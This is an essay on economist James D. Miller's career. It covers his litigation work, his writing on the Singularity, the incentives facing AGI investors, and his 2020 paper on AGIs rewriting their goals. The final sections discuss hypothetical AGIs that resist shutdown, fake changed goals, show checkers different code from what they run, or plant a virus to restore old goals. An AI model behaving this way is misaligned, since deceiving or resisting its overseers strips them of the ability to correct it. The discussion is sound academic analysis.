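# James D. Miller: Smith College Economist and Writer on the Singularity

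## Education, Smith College and "Game Theory at Work"

James D. Miller is a professor of economics at Smith College, a women's liberal arts college in Massachusetts. He holds a law degree and a doctorate in economics, and has written about lawsuits, business strategy, personal investing and campus politics. He also writes about what would happen to the economy and humanity if machines became smarter than people. *James Miller*, his Smith College faculty page, lists his specialties as law and economics, game theory and the economics of future technology.

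Economists can contribute to that last subject because they already have a theory of how goal-seeking agents behave. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and economists predict behavior by assuming that people choose the highest-ranked outcome within their reach. AI theorists borrowed utility functions to reason about machines that nobody had yet built. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, extends the same reasoning to rivals and partners. Much of it concerns credible commitment, meaning a promise or threat that others believe because whoever made it would in fact carry it out. Applying these ideas to machines is not straightforward, because real people are only roughly consistent in what they want, and it is an open question whether machines would be more consistent.

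Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people intend. The Singularity is a period in which machine or enhanced human intelligence transforms civilization faster than people can foresee. Miller's *Singularity Rising* (2012) takes its title from the term. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and Miller counts a superintelligence with the wrong goals as one.

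According to Miller's curriculum vitae, he earned a BA at Wesleyan University in 1988, an MA in economics at Yale in 1989, and a law degree in 1992 at Stanford, where he was a member of the law review. The University of Chicago awarded him his doctorate in January 1997, six months after he started work at Smith. BenBella Books, which later published him, says on its author page, *James D. Miller*, that his dissertation adviser was a Nobel Prize winner, but doesn't give a name. Miller has named another of his advisers as Richard Posner, the federal judge best known for applying economics to law. Smith's trustees promoted Miller from associate to full professor in March 2017, more than twenty years after he arrived, according to the college's *Faculty Members Approved for Tenure and Promotion* (2017).

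### Settling lawsuits by lottery

Trials puzzle economists because they waste money. Suppose both sides know that a court would award the plaintiff $1 million, and that each side would spend $200,000 on the trial. The plaintiff would gain $800,000 and the defendant would lose $1.2 million, so any settlement between those figures would leave both better off. One common explanation for why people still go to court is asymmetric information, where one side knows something that the other does not and cannot prove it. For example, the plaintiff may know that the case is worth $1 million, but the defendant suspects a bluff and the talks fail.

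Miller's dissertation dealt with this problem, as did his article Miller (1997), *Using Lotteries to Expand the Range of Litigation Settlements*, in the *Journal of Legal Studies*. He argued that if the game-theoretic models of litigation are right, people in a lawsuit should include lotteries in their settlements. He later gave an example in a comment on Jacob Steinhardt's essay *The Power of Noise* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. A plaintiff who cannot get $1 million by asking for it proposes a coin flip. On heads, the two sides settle for $1 million. On tails, they go to trial, and the plaintiff pays the defendant a big penalty if he wins less than $1 million.

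Under these terms, an honest plaintiff gets $1 million half the time and $800,000 the other half, for an average of $900,000, while the defendant's average bill falls from $1.2 million to $1.1 million. Suppose instead that the plaintiff is bluffing, his case is really worth $400,000, and the penalty is $500,000 (Miller left the size open). On heads he collects $1 million. On tails he wins $400,000 but spends $200,000 on the trial and pays the $500,000 penalty, for a net loss of $300,000. His average is $350,000, less than the roughly $400,000 he could have settled for by telling the truth. Only plaintiffs with strong cases gain by offering the lottery, so the defendant can infer from the offer that the case is strong.

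Weighting the coin toward settlement would save more in legal fees, but it would also make bluffing safer, so the penalty would have to grow. With a nine-in-ten chance of settlement, deterring the same bluffer would take a penalty of more than $5.2 million, which many plaintiffs could never pay. Juries are also unpredictable, so an honest plaintiff runs some risk of paying the penalty too. That risk seems tolerable with a fair coin, because a one-in-twenty chance of a bad verdict costs him $12,500 on average in penalties, while he expects to save $100,000 by avoiding half of his trials.

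The article also covered plea bargains, child custody disputes, and people who go to court because both sides are too optimistic. Miller argued that such people would have an incentive to agree to lotteries even when the lotteries made them worse off.

As far as Miller could see, litigants do not use lotteries to settle cases. He ended the dissertation by counting this as evidence against his starting theory that asymmetric information stops people from settling, since if the theory were right, they ought to be using lotteries. One possible objection is that nobody has thought of the idea, but Miller says he published it in a prestigious journal, told many high-status people about it, and still saw no lotteries.

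Posner's reaction suggests a better reply. Miller says Posner liked the idea but told him that it went strongly against legal culture and that he would be impeached if he used lotteries as a judge. In Miller's scheme the parties, not the judge, flip the coin, but they need a court to enforce the penalty afterwards, and American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that they regard as penalties. Lawyers who expect that refusal have a good reason to avoid lotteries, whether or not asymmetric information keeps their clients from settling. So the absence of lotteries is probably weaker evidence against the theory than Miller took it to be in his dissertation.

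In 2001 Miller and Lixin Gao published "Creating a Subpoena-Proof Diary", which proposed a technological way around courts' power to order people to hand over their private writing. *Forbes* ran a paragraph about the article in its August 6 issue that year.

Other papers from these years also deal with how to get the truth from someone who may gain by lying. Miller published "Perjury and Information Weighting" in 2001, and in 2002 he and Debbie Felton wrote "Truth Inducement in Greek Myth", along with a companion piece on using the myths to teach game theory. Miller returned to lotteries in 2003, in a paper with Matt Morey about transferring systematic risk, which investors cannot diversify away, to people who buy lottery tickets.

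### A game theory book for business people

Miller's *Game Theory at Work*, published by McGraw-Hill in 2003, is a trade book on how to "outthink and outmaneuver" competitors, as its subtitle puts it. The publisher marketed it to people at every level of a business as a book that avoids the mathematics. It covers negotiation, pricing, branding, marketing and strategic alliances. Miller's advice starts with looking at what competitors are doing and working out how to respond to their moves before settling on a strategy. The book also came out in Japanese, Korean and both traditional and simplified Chinese, with a separate edition for India. McGraw-Hill published Miller's textbook, *Principles of Microeconomics*, in February 2008.

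A standard example, with invented figures, shows how much game theory a reader can do without algebra. A store has no competitors in its town and earns $10 million a year. A rival is considering opening across the street, and the store threatens to start a price war if the rival opens. Should the rival believe the threat?

| What happens | Store earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays away | $10 million | $0 |
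| Rival opens, store keeps its prices | $3 million | $3 million |
| Rival opens, store starts a price war | −$1 million | −$2 million |

Starting at the end gives the answer. Once the rival has opened, the store can keep its prices and earn $3 million or carry out its threat and lose $1 million, so it will keep its prices. The rival can work this out in advance, so it ignores the threat and opens.

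Now suppose that the store first signs a public guarantee to pay its customers $5 million in refunds if it ever fails to undercut a local competitor. Keeping its prices after the rival opens would now leave the store $2 million down ($3 million less the refunds), which is worse than the $1 million it would lose in a price war. The rival can see that the store would fight, so it stays away. The store goes on earning $10 million and never pays a refund. People tend to find it strange that the store benefits from making one of its own options worse, but this is how credible commitment works. The plaintiff in the lottery scheme does the same thing when he volunteers for a penalty he does not expect to pay.

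McGraw-Hill overstates what the theory can do when it markets game theory as a "proven tool" and says the book will let businesses "eliminate potentially lethal uncertainty". The answer to the store's problem depends on the rival knowing the figures in the table, but real competitors mostly guess. Without the guarantee, a rival that thinks the store's owner might start a price war out of spite should, on these figures, open if it puts the chance of a war below 60% and stay away if it puts the chance higher. The rival can use game theory to calculate that threshold, but not to judge how spiteful the owner is, which is what it most needs to know.

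### Columns, a candidacy and a tenure dispute

Miller has written for newspapers, magazines and websites for most of his career, and his CV lists well over two hundred pieces. He wrote regularly for CNBC.com from December 1999 to March 2001, as the dot-com boom peaked and collapsed. His articles there included "Profit Pipe Dream for Many E-Tailers" and "Deep Pockets Don't Matter". He contributed frequently to the website Tech Central Station from 2002, and had a column in *Better Investing*, a magazine for individual investors, from 2005 to 2014. In many of his political pieces, such as "Saudi Terror Insurance" (2003) and "Why Assistant Professors Should Earn More Than the Tenured" (2008), he looks for an incentive that someone could change. He had published "Robot Economics" by August 2003, nine years before his book on the Singularity.

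Miller is politically conservative. In 2004 he ran for the Massachusetts State Senate in the Hampshire and Franklin district, winning the Republican nomination unopposed but losing the general election.

A year earlier, Miller had appeared on national television twice to talk about academic freedom. An archived copy of his CV lists six minutes on MSNBC's *Scarborough Country* on June 11, 2003, and five on Fox News's *The O'Reilly Factor* on June 20. The second appearance, at least, stemmed from his own fight for tenure, which Boston Magazine's *How Liberal Professors Are Ruining College* (2016) recounts.

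Miller's tenure dispute goes back to *Campus Colors* (2001), a National Review Online column he wrote as an untenured assistant professor. He argued that left-wing professors dominate universities and that young scholars have to produce research that pleases them. He singled out women's studies as a field where only one kind of conclusion leads to a permanent job. He came up for tenure the following year and lost by two votes. Professors had to explain their votes in letters. According to Boston Magazine, one objected to Miller's criticism of the economics of tenure in his game theory book, and another wrote that she found the column's views disturbing. "They didn't say I was wrong," Miller told the magazine. "They said I shouldn't have said that." After more than a year, Smith's board of trustees overturned the decision.

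The economist Eric Rasmusen sympathized with Miller but also presented some of the other side in his blog post *The Tenure Case of Economist James Smith at Smith College* (2004), whose title gets Miller's surname wrong. He quoted an account of the two letters according to which neither professor gave the criticism of academia as a main reason for voting no. He also noted that Miller's CV showed "not much research", though he added that Smith is a college, not a university. He was still appalled that anyone would put an objection to the criticism in writing, and he reported that a grievance committee had taken Miller's side.

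It seems clear that at least one voter held Miller's published opinions against him and said so. It is harder to tell whether those opinions cost him tenure. They could have, since the margin was two votes, but the account Rasmusen quoted suggests that both professors had stronger reasons, and the trustees' reversal does not show which of the committee's reasons they rejected.

Miller has since made a point of using the protection he won. In *Like the Campus Thought Police* (2019), a column for the online magazine Quillette, he attacked Smith for putting its police chief on leave after the chief had "liked" tweets in support of President Trump, a border wall and the National Rifle Association. Miller wrote that he could publish the piece because he had tenure, "a fancy law degree" and a neurodiverse brain that makes him care less than most people about what others think of him. He added that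 almost everyone else at Smith had far less protection. He said his greatest fear was that colleges might one day make applicants watch videos about diversity while machine-learning software scanned their faces for signs of skepticism, and then reject the skeptics.

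## "Singularity Rising" and the economics of expecting superintelligence

Miller's column "Robot Economics", published by Tech Central Station on August 19, 2003, argued that humans would still have something to sell even if robots could make everything better, contrary to a common fear. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle from trade theory that even someone who is worse at every task can gain by specializing in the one where they are least far behind. Econlib (2003) quoted his example of a world whose only goods are wine and cake. If robots bake so much cake that one bottle of wine buys a thousand cakes, people can profitably make wine. If robots instead produce huge amounts of wine, people can profitably bake cake. Miller concluded that at least one of the two must always be profitable for humans.

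One Econlib reader objected that robots want neither wine nor cake, so they have no reason to trade. He apologized later that day, having realized that people gain from the cheap cake whether or not the robots want anything in return. Another reader pointed out that nobody can eat unlimited cake, and suggested that raw materials would become the valuable thing to own. This objection seems more serious to me, because comparative advantage guarantees that people can sell something but not that they will earn enough to live on. If robots bid up the price of land and energy, an hour of winemaking might not earn enough to buy dinner.

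### From robots to "bots"

Tech Central Station also ran Miller's "The Singular Sensation" in August 2005, and his CV lists him as a speaker at the 2008 Singularity Summit. He argued there that merely expecting a Singularity would change how people behave, years before anyone built a superhuman machine.

He made a similar point that November in "Billion Dollar Bots", a guest post on the blog Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating how suddenly superhuman AI would arrive. The "bots" are whole-brain emulations, meaning software copies of particular human brains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reprinted the post in its 2013 book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

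Miller observed that better software can make up for worse hardware, and the reverse. The first bot might therefore run on bad software and an enormous amount of hardware. A group with $300 million could rent off-peak computing power instead of buying a computer, and get roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for the thousand hours it needed to prove that its bot worked. This bot might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one, and it would lose money, but it would guarantee its makers a place in the history books. Everyone would then expect the price to fall until bots remade the economy, and Miller thought that governments would respond by spending trillions on crash programs.

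Miller worried most about the American and Chinese militaries. Both might prefer that everyone slow down and make the bots safe, but each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. Hanson replied that people need not treat the technology as a race with a winner. Miller suggested that Hanson ask what John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, would do, since von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union.

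In the same debate, Miller argued that a firm with an inferior bot design could still raise all the money it wanted if investors expected it to be profitable in the long run. Carl Shulman, another participant, replied that this holds only if lenders expect the law to enforce repayment. A firm that had set off an intelligence explosion might be beyond the reach of any court. Miller's later work on investors develops this possibility much further.

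### Saving for a future without money

Expecting a Singularity could change how people save now. In an invented example, a saver puts away $1,000 for 20 years and normally wants a return of 3% a year, which would give her about $1,806. She then comes to believe there is a 50% chance that money will no longer matter by the time she needs it, because everyone will either be dead or have all they want. To get the same average benefit, she needs twice as much, about $3,612, in the half of cases where money still matters. That takes a return of about 6.6% a year, since 1.03 × 2^(1/20) ≈ 1.066. If she were saving for ten years with the same 50% risk, she would need about 10.4% a year.

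The calculation leaves out her attitude to risk, but it clearly implies that she'll save less unless she earns a higher return. If enough people think as she does, interest rates should rise. In 2016 Miller argued in *Business Insider* that genetically enhancing children could also raise interest rates.

Economists have since used similar reasoning to infer from financial markets what investors expect of AI. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill them, or if they expect it to make them much richer, because an extra dollar will then mean less to them later. Either belief should push up real (after-inflation) interest rates. In an earlier version of the work, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative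 AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong about it.

AI has advanced so much since then that I put more weight on markets having been wrong. But low interest rates could have other explanations. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. If growth mostly brings better goods, rather than more of the same ones, a dollar might buy more happiness in the future than it does today, which is a reason to save.

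Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, derived high interest rates from nearly the opposite of Miller's assumption. In his model, AI takes over work that people used to do, and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. How much AI a household controls depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. When control is proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. These results come from a model rather than market data, but they make it harder to infer investors' beliefs from interest rates. High rates could mean that investors expect their wealth to become worthless or to matter more than ever. The advice to an ordinary saver would be to spend in the first case and save in the second.

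### A company that might destroy the value of money

Miller's most careful treatment of the worthless-money case is *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity* (2012), a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. He imagines a firm trying to build an AGI, with three possible results:

- **Unsuccessful:** the firm fails and its investors lose money.
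- **Riches:** the firm builds a profitable AGI, and money keeps its value.
- **Foom:** the AGI improves itself until it is vastly smarter than people, and past investments lose their value.

Yudkowsky calls such an intelligence explosion "foom." It could make investments worthless without being a disaster in Miller's sense, if scarcity ended, if new rulers ignored old property rights, or if everyone became so rich that earlier savings were trivial.

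Miller then asks what a small, self-interested investor would do. Such an investor can't affect whether a foom happens or what kind it is, and will be treated the same afterwards whether or not he bought shares. So he considers only the cases where money survives. Suppose two research plans each have a 98% chance of failure, a 1% chance of riches and a 1% chance of a foom. The first plan's foom would create a utopia, and the second's would kill everyone. The investor is indifferent between the plans if they cost the same, and prefers the deadly one if it is slightly cheaper.

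Miller gave a more intuitive version in a MIRI interview, *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (Muehlhauser, 2013). He argued that you should be willing to bet everything you own that an asteroid will miss the Earth, because if you lose, nobody will be around to collect. Now suppose a firm can't raise money because its chance of success is too low. It switches to a plan that is just as likely to succeed but would destroy humanity if it failed. The firm can now truthfully tell investors that other companies' shares are unlikely to do better.

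The table compares the firm's shares with a government bond. The bond is worth more than the shares if the firm merely fails, but both are worthless after a foom. I made up the numbers for the asteroid-style plans. Paths 7 and 8 are Miller's own.

| Plan | Unsuccessful | Riches | Foom | Chance that shares beat the bond, if money survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 90% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
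| Same plan, but failure kills everyone | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Miller's Path 7 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Miller's Path 8 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 50% |

Miller uses Paths 7 and 8 to show that a firm might launch thousands of self-improving programs, hoping that one pays off. An investor choosing between shares and bonds should like the two paths equally, even though Path 8 almost certainly ends in a foom.

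I think this example is weaker than the asteroid example because people can also spend their money. The shares pay off half the time under Path 7 and one time in a hundred under Path 8. Someone who understood Path 8 would probably take a vacation instead of buying either the shares or the bond. But if failure means extinction, as in the table's first two rows, the chance of a payoff stays at 10%. That change makes the shares more attractive relative to bonds and no less attractive relative to a vacation, so the incentive that worries Miller remains.

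Another of his cases concerns credible commitment. Suppose a firm that builds an AGI can choose between riches and a foom. Investors get nothing for their shares after a foom, so the firm has to promise them that it will choose riches. They will believe the promise if a foom would be deadly, but not if it would create a utopia, since everyone, including the investors, would prefer the utopia. The firm therefore has a reason to avoid any programming framework that would make its AGI friendly. A store can similarly make its threat of a price war believable by signing a refund guarantee, but the firm's commitment depends on a foom that would end the world and could be triggered by accident. Miller notes that a firm might still adopt a friendly framework if it made failure less likely and did not guarantee that a deliberate foom would be good.

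Competition adds to the danger. Miller tells a story about conjurers who each choose how much power to give a genie. With too little power the genie is useless, and with too much it destroys the world, but nobody knows how much is too much. Suppose you think genies are equally likely to be naturally strong or naturally weak. If they are strong, there is a 90% chance that some rival will destroy the world, and if they are weak, a 10% chance (again, my numbers). Your choice matters only if no rival destroys the world, and in nine out of ten such cases genies are weak. So you should give yours more power than you would if you were alone. Your rivals will reason the same way, which makes it even more likely that a strong genie destroys the world and gives you a reason to add still more power.

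The effect disappears if either every AGI would undergo an intelligence explosion or none would. It also becomes ambiguous if several useful AGIs would create so much wealth that the reward for building one would shrink, since a smaller reward is less worth the risk. Miller concludes that in a military race, where losing to a rival is terrible, developers have a clear incentive to build more powerful AGI.

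Muehlhauser objected that people don't want to die and might refuse to fund the project. Miller answered with the analogy of a mine containing a precious metal and a monster that could destroy civilization. If you refuse to invest, somebody who doesn't believe in the monster will take your place, and if this mine never opens, another company or a government will eventually dig there. You bear the risk either way, so you might as well share in the profits. A selfish investor considers only how much his own investment changes the probability of doom, and that change is close to zero.

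In the chapter, Miller supports this with the behavior of people who believe in the Singularity. Many of them, himself included, thought that donations to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, would improve humanity's chances, but they still spent money on vacations, candy and video games. He added that even if investors cared a little about their influence, they would ignore most of the harm to everybody else.

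Some evidence supports his prediction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a Center for AI Safety statement warning of the risk of human extinction from AI, and investors later put far more money into their companies. However, investors who didn't believe the warning would have done the same.

Miller was pessimistic about remedies. He thought that national regulation would put a country at a military and economic disadvantage, that governments would fail to cooperate, just as they had failed to on climate change, and that small groups could work in secret anyway. His best hope was a charity such as the Singularity Institute, which might make safe designs cheaper to follow. By 2013 he was a research advisor to the institute.

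Hanson's comment, printed after the chapter, accepted the logic but called the assumptions extreme and unlikely. He expected many firms in an industry to each contribute a small part, rather than one public company to remake the world overnight. He also thought private firms were more likely than public ones to attempt something so ambitious. 83.2% of private firms are managed by a controlling shareholder, and such an owner would consider futures in which money is worthless because his decisions could affect those futures.

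Miller conceded in the interview that his analysis is worthless if a foom is sufficiently unlikely, and that the history of technology supports Hanson's view. He still saw a significant chance of an AGI going from human-level to vastly superhuman within days, largely because of Yudkowsky's arguments. Muehlhauser responded that other histories are also relevant. Yudkowsky, for example, had argued from the evolution of human brains that an intelligence explosion was likely.

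I think Miller conceded too much. Hanson's gradual industry undermines the comparison with bonds, because most firms in it could fail without destroying the world. But the simpler point, that investors ignore harms they can't individually prevent, applies even better to an industry where each firm contributes only a little. As for ownership, a controlling shareholder who believes his rivals will dig up the monster anyway has much the same excuse as a small investor.

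### The book and its critics

BenBella published Miller's *Singularity Rising* on October 16, 2012. The investor Peter Thiel endorsed the book, as did Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who wrote "The Coming Technological Singularity". The book's basic case, as summarized in Technology Liberation Front's *James Miller on the economics of the singularity* (2012), is that brains are organic computers, computers keep getting better, and economic output comes from brains. Machines smarter than people could therefore produce things that we can't yet imagine.

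Miller discusses several routes to a Singularity: an AI might rewrite its own software, engineers might copy human brains into computers, or biologists might make people smarter through genetic changes and drugs. For the AI route, he describes a program that searches its own code for an improvement, makes a copy with the change, and tests whether the copy is smarter. If it is, the copy takes over and repeats the process, finding improvements that its predecessor missed. Such an AI could kill people without hating them, by using up resources they need to live, if its goals gave it no reason to care about them. Military competition makes this outcome more likely because it rewards whoever deploys first.

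Brain emulation brings back the problem that "Robot Economics" left open. Once someone has copied a skilled worker, making more copies costs little, and competition pushes wages down toward the cost of running one more, which may be far less than a person needs for food and housing. *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising* (Danaylov, 2013) lists a scenario in which billions of cheap AIs drive human wages to almost nothing while making investors rich. Comparative advantage could still hold in such a world, but people living on wages would be in serious trouble, though shareholders might be fine.

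In the gentler biological scenarios, drugs developed to treat Alzheimer's disease or keep soldiers alert also raise healthy people's IQs, which adds a percentage point to world economic growth. Other technologies in these scenarios offset the damage that poverty does to people's minds, so global inequality falls. Miller also argues that cheap information goods could narrow the gap between what rich and poor people consume, and that people who expect a Singularity should already be changing their decisions about saving, education and long-term investment.

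The most useful review is Hanson's *Miller's Singularity Rising*, although Hanson was not a neutral reader, because the chapter on emulations draws heavily on his work. He complained that Miller never says which route is likely or when it might happen. Yet Miller calls Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity by 2045 "robust" and gives readers personal advice as if they would live to see it. Hanson also noticed that Miller imagines emulations as a large economy of competing workers but AI as a single all-powerful machine, without explaining why. That gap is significant because the choice largely determines whether the main worry is a threat to people's wages from many competing AIs or a threat to their lives from a single dominant one.

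Their main disagreement was about speed. Miller suggested that an AI could go from human-level to overwhelmingly superhuman in "weeks, days, or even hours". He argued that self-copying nanotechnology factories might double every hour, that a chimpanzee and von Neumann are close together on the scale of possible minds, and that an AI could use brain designs that evolution could never reach. Hanson didn't see how any of this would let one machine overtake the rest of the world in weeks. Miller had presented Hanson's side fairly in the book, comparing the lone AI to a James Bond villain whose few henchmen out-invent every weapons laboratory on Earth. Miller agreed that an AI only slightly smarter than von Neumann would have no chance, but thought a sufficiently smart one could do it. This leaves open how an AI would get from slightly smarter to sufficiently smart before anyone else catches up.

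Hanson credited Miller with some original ideas, including that AI development might slow down just before an expected explosion if investors think everyone will gain or lose equally whether or not they invested. This fits the vacation objection to Path 8, and it suggests that Miller's two main ideas about investors partly offset each other. People who expect money to become worthless will find a reckless AI company more attractive than a bond, but they will also be less willing to invest in anything.

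Miller has been more cautious about what governments should do. In a 2015 interview with Emerj, he said the right policy depends on whether you expect the Singularity to be great or awful. If you expect it to be great, governments should speed up investment, for example by cutting business taxes, but if you expect it to be awful, they might want to slow technology down, which is harder.

By late 2026, some of his predictions could be checked. The 2012 chapter listed writing software among the jobs that would make an AGI company rich, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. "Billion Dollar Bots" was right that people would come to expect transformative AI well before it dominated the economy, but wrong about the first capable systems, which learned from human writing instead of copying anyone's brain and write much faster than people do. Companies, not governments,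 have done most of the spending on AI.

Kurzweil's 2045 date is still 19 years away, though it looks much less bold than it did in 2012. Hanson has been closer to right about speed so far, since AI has improved over years and several companies have stayed close to one another. But Miller's claim was about what happens once an AI can improve itself without human help, and AI is only now taking over a growing share of the research that produces its successors.

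## Papers on the goals of artificial agents and on extinction risk

Up to 2012, Miller wrote mostly about what people would do if they expected a superintelligence. His later academic papers deal more with the goals such a machine would have and with whether humanity is likely to survive. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on extreme risks from technology, gave him $78,289 for a project called "Utility Functions: A Guide for Artificial General Intelligence Theorists". Miller says on his CV that the grant led to two academic articles.

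The grant supported his most ambitious paper on machine goals, which he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Häggström (2020) described it on his blog as a close look at the parts of the standard theory of AI goals that run into problems when an AI has to deal with other agents.

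### An AGI that rewrites its own goals

That theory starts with the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to making paperclips or counting grains of sand. The thesis matters for safety because it implies that we can't assume a machine smart enough to be dangerous would also see that it should leave people alone.

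In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The weak version holds that more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, while the strong version holds that this is true in every environment. They accept the weak version but argue against the strong one.

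A rational agent normally has good reason to leave its goals alone. A paperclip maximizer considering a switch to thumbtacks would judge the switch by how many paperclips it would produce, and so would reject it. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expected AIs to protect their utility functions for this reason, but he allowed three exceptions. An AI might have a goal that refers to its own goals, or it might delete part of a long utility function to save memory. In the third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an AI could add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and show the change to its rivals so that they would be less likely to attack.

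Miller and colleagues apply this to promises, using a game between an AGI and a woman called Alice. Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the AGI promises to reward her if she plays Nice. The payoffs below are illustrative, since the original game has no numbers.

| Alice plays | The AGI then | Paperclips made | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | pays nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Nice | breaks its promise | 10 | −1 |
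| Nice | pays the reward | 7 | 2 |

If Alice plays Nice, the AGI can make ten paperclips by breaking its promise or seven by keeping it, so it will break it. Alice expects this and plays Mean, and the AGI makes only four. Suppose the AGI first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of five paperclips, and lets Alice check the new code. Breaking the promise is now worth five to the AGI and keeping it is worth seven, so Alice plays Nice. The AGI makes seven paperclips, three more than it would have made if it had continued to care only about paperclips. A store that signs a refund guarantee does something similar, though it changes what it will have to pay rather than what it wants.

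Bostrom had already listed this kind of case, which he called social signaling, among the reasons an agent might change its final goals. Miller and colleagues add the link to intelligence. An AGI has to anticipate Alice's reasoning before it can see any point in the change, and the better it understands game theory, the more of these useful changes it will find. Two AGIs that start out with the same goal could therefore end up with different goals because one is smarter. A brilliant agent that cares only about paperclips might not keep that goal in Alice's world, though it could in a world without other powerful agents. If so, the strong thesis is false, but the weak one still holds.

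How much an AGI changes its goals depends on its competition. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else can ignore what others think of it and keep its goals. One that faces a few strong rivals will probably change them somewhat. If many evenly matched AGIs are fighting over scarce resources and can't agree to limit the competition, Miller and colleagues expect them to give up almost all of their original goals.

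They explain this with a story one of them tells game theory students on the first day of class. A city close to famine asks Lord Voldemort for help. He destroys its remaining food, then offers to free 70% of the inhabitants from ever needing to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. Anyone who holds back can lose their place to someone who doesn't, so the survivors end up barely better off than the dead. The AGIs would mutilate their goals in the same way. If an AGI that gives loyalty to allies 51% of the weight in its utility function attracts better allies than one that gives it 50%, AGIs would face pressure to keep raising that weight until it is close to 100%.

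Becoming more trustworthy isn't always an advantage, though. Suppose an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. If everyone knows that the AGI cannot lie, it will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true. Its silence will then reveal a weak castle, so it will lose the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AGI can lie, nobody will believe its announcements, and the attacker will always raid the fields. The AGI is better off being able to lie if a raid is less than half as bad as losing the castle.

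Bargaining has a similar complication. An agent that hates to accept less than $80 out of $100 will probably get $80, but two such agents bargaining with each other will get nothing. Predicting that a smart AGI will change its goals is therefore much easier than predicting what it will change them to.

### What the argument depends on

Alice has to be able to see the change. Miller and colleagues suggest that AGIs could show each other their code, or submit it to a program that reports only their utility functions. Even an AGI that hid its code would reveal something about its goals through its actions. But today's AIs have no line of code that specifies their goals. Their behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, which researchers can only partly interpret. An AGI could also show Alice one program and run another. One reviewer, in a report the journal published with the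 paper, added that seeing an agent's goals now may not help much if it can rewrite them a moment later.

The change also has to last. The AGI would best serve its original goal by changing just long enough to win Alice's trust, so it might hide a virus that later restores that goal. After the change, it would no longer want the old goal back and would use resources to look for traps its earlier self had set. Other agents would also know about this risk and trust the AGI less.

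Changing goals once can also lead to a second change that is much worse by the original standard. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The former paperclip maximizer agrees to hate paperclips, as does its ally, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. It could have protected itself by ruling out any later change that its original utility function would reject, but an ally would worry about any provision that made it easier for the old goal to return.

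It's also not clear that a more intelligent AGI would be more likely to really change its goals. In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip maximizer with roughly human-level intelligence wants to stop its worried programmers from turning it off. It considers pretending to care about them, but calculates that they would be too likely to catch it, so it really does change its goals. A smarter AGI might get away with pretending. The outcome depends on how smart the AGI is compared with whoever is checking, and past some point more intelligence could favor keeping the original goal. Goals would still depend on intelligence, as Miller and colleagues claim, but in a way that is much less reassuring for the programmers.

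The same reviewer asked why the AGI needs new goals at all. If keeping promises leads to more paperclips, it could keep its promises and still care only about paperclips. Miller and colleagues replied with the example of a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions, who will shoot unless the AGI changes its goal. The reviewer accepted the example but doubted that it generalized. Alice's game seems like a better answer, since an AGI that cares only about paperclips will want to break its promise when the time comes to keep it.

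However, this assumes that the AGI decides afresh at each step. Another reviewer pointed out that an agent following updateless decision theory acts on the plan that would have been best to adopt from the start. It would pay Alice without needing to change what it wants, and a smart AGI might prefer to adopt this decision theory rather than change its goals. Miller and colleagues chose not to address the issue. This is probably the most serious objection to the paper, because the AGI would behave much as they predict but the strong thesis would survive. Häggström acknowledged in a footnote to a later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), that a similar blackmail example seems not to work against functional decision theory, a related approach.

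Defenders of orthogonality can accept most of the paper. The thesis, as Stuart Armstrong states it in *General purpose intelligence*, requires only that for any given goal, a highly intelligent algorithm with that goal could exist in theory, and competition among AGIs doesn't make such an algorithm impossible. Häggström himself defended the thesis in 2021 against two philosophers who thought that a superintelligence would reflect on its goals and improve them. He argued that a superintelligence would rarely or never change its final goals outside special game-theoretic situations, and cited his paper with Miller and Yampolskiy for those exceptions.

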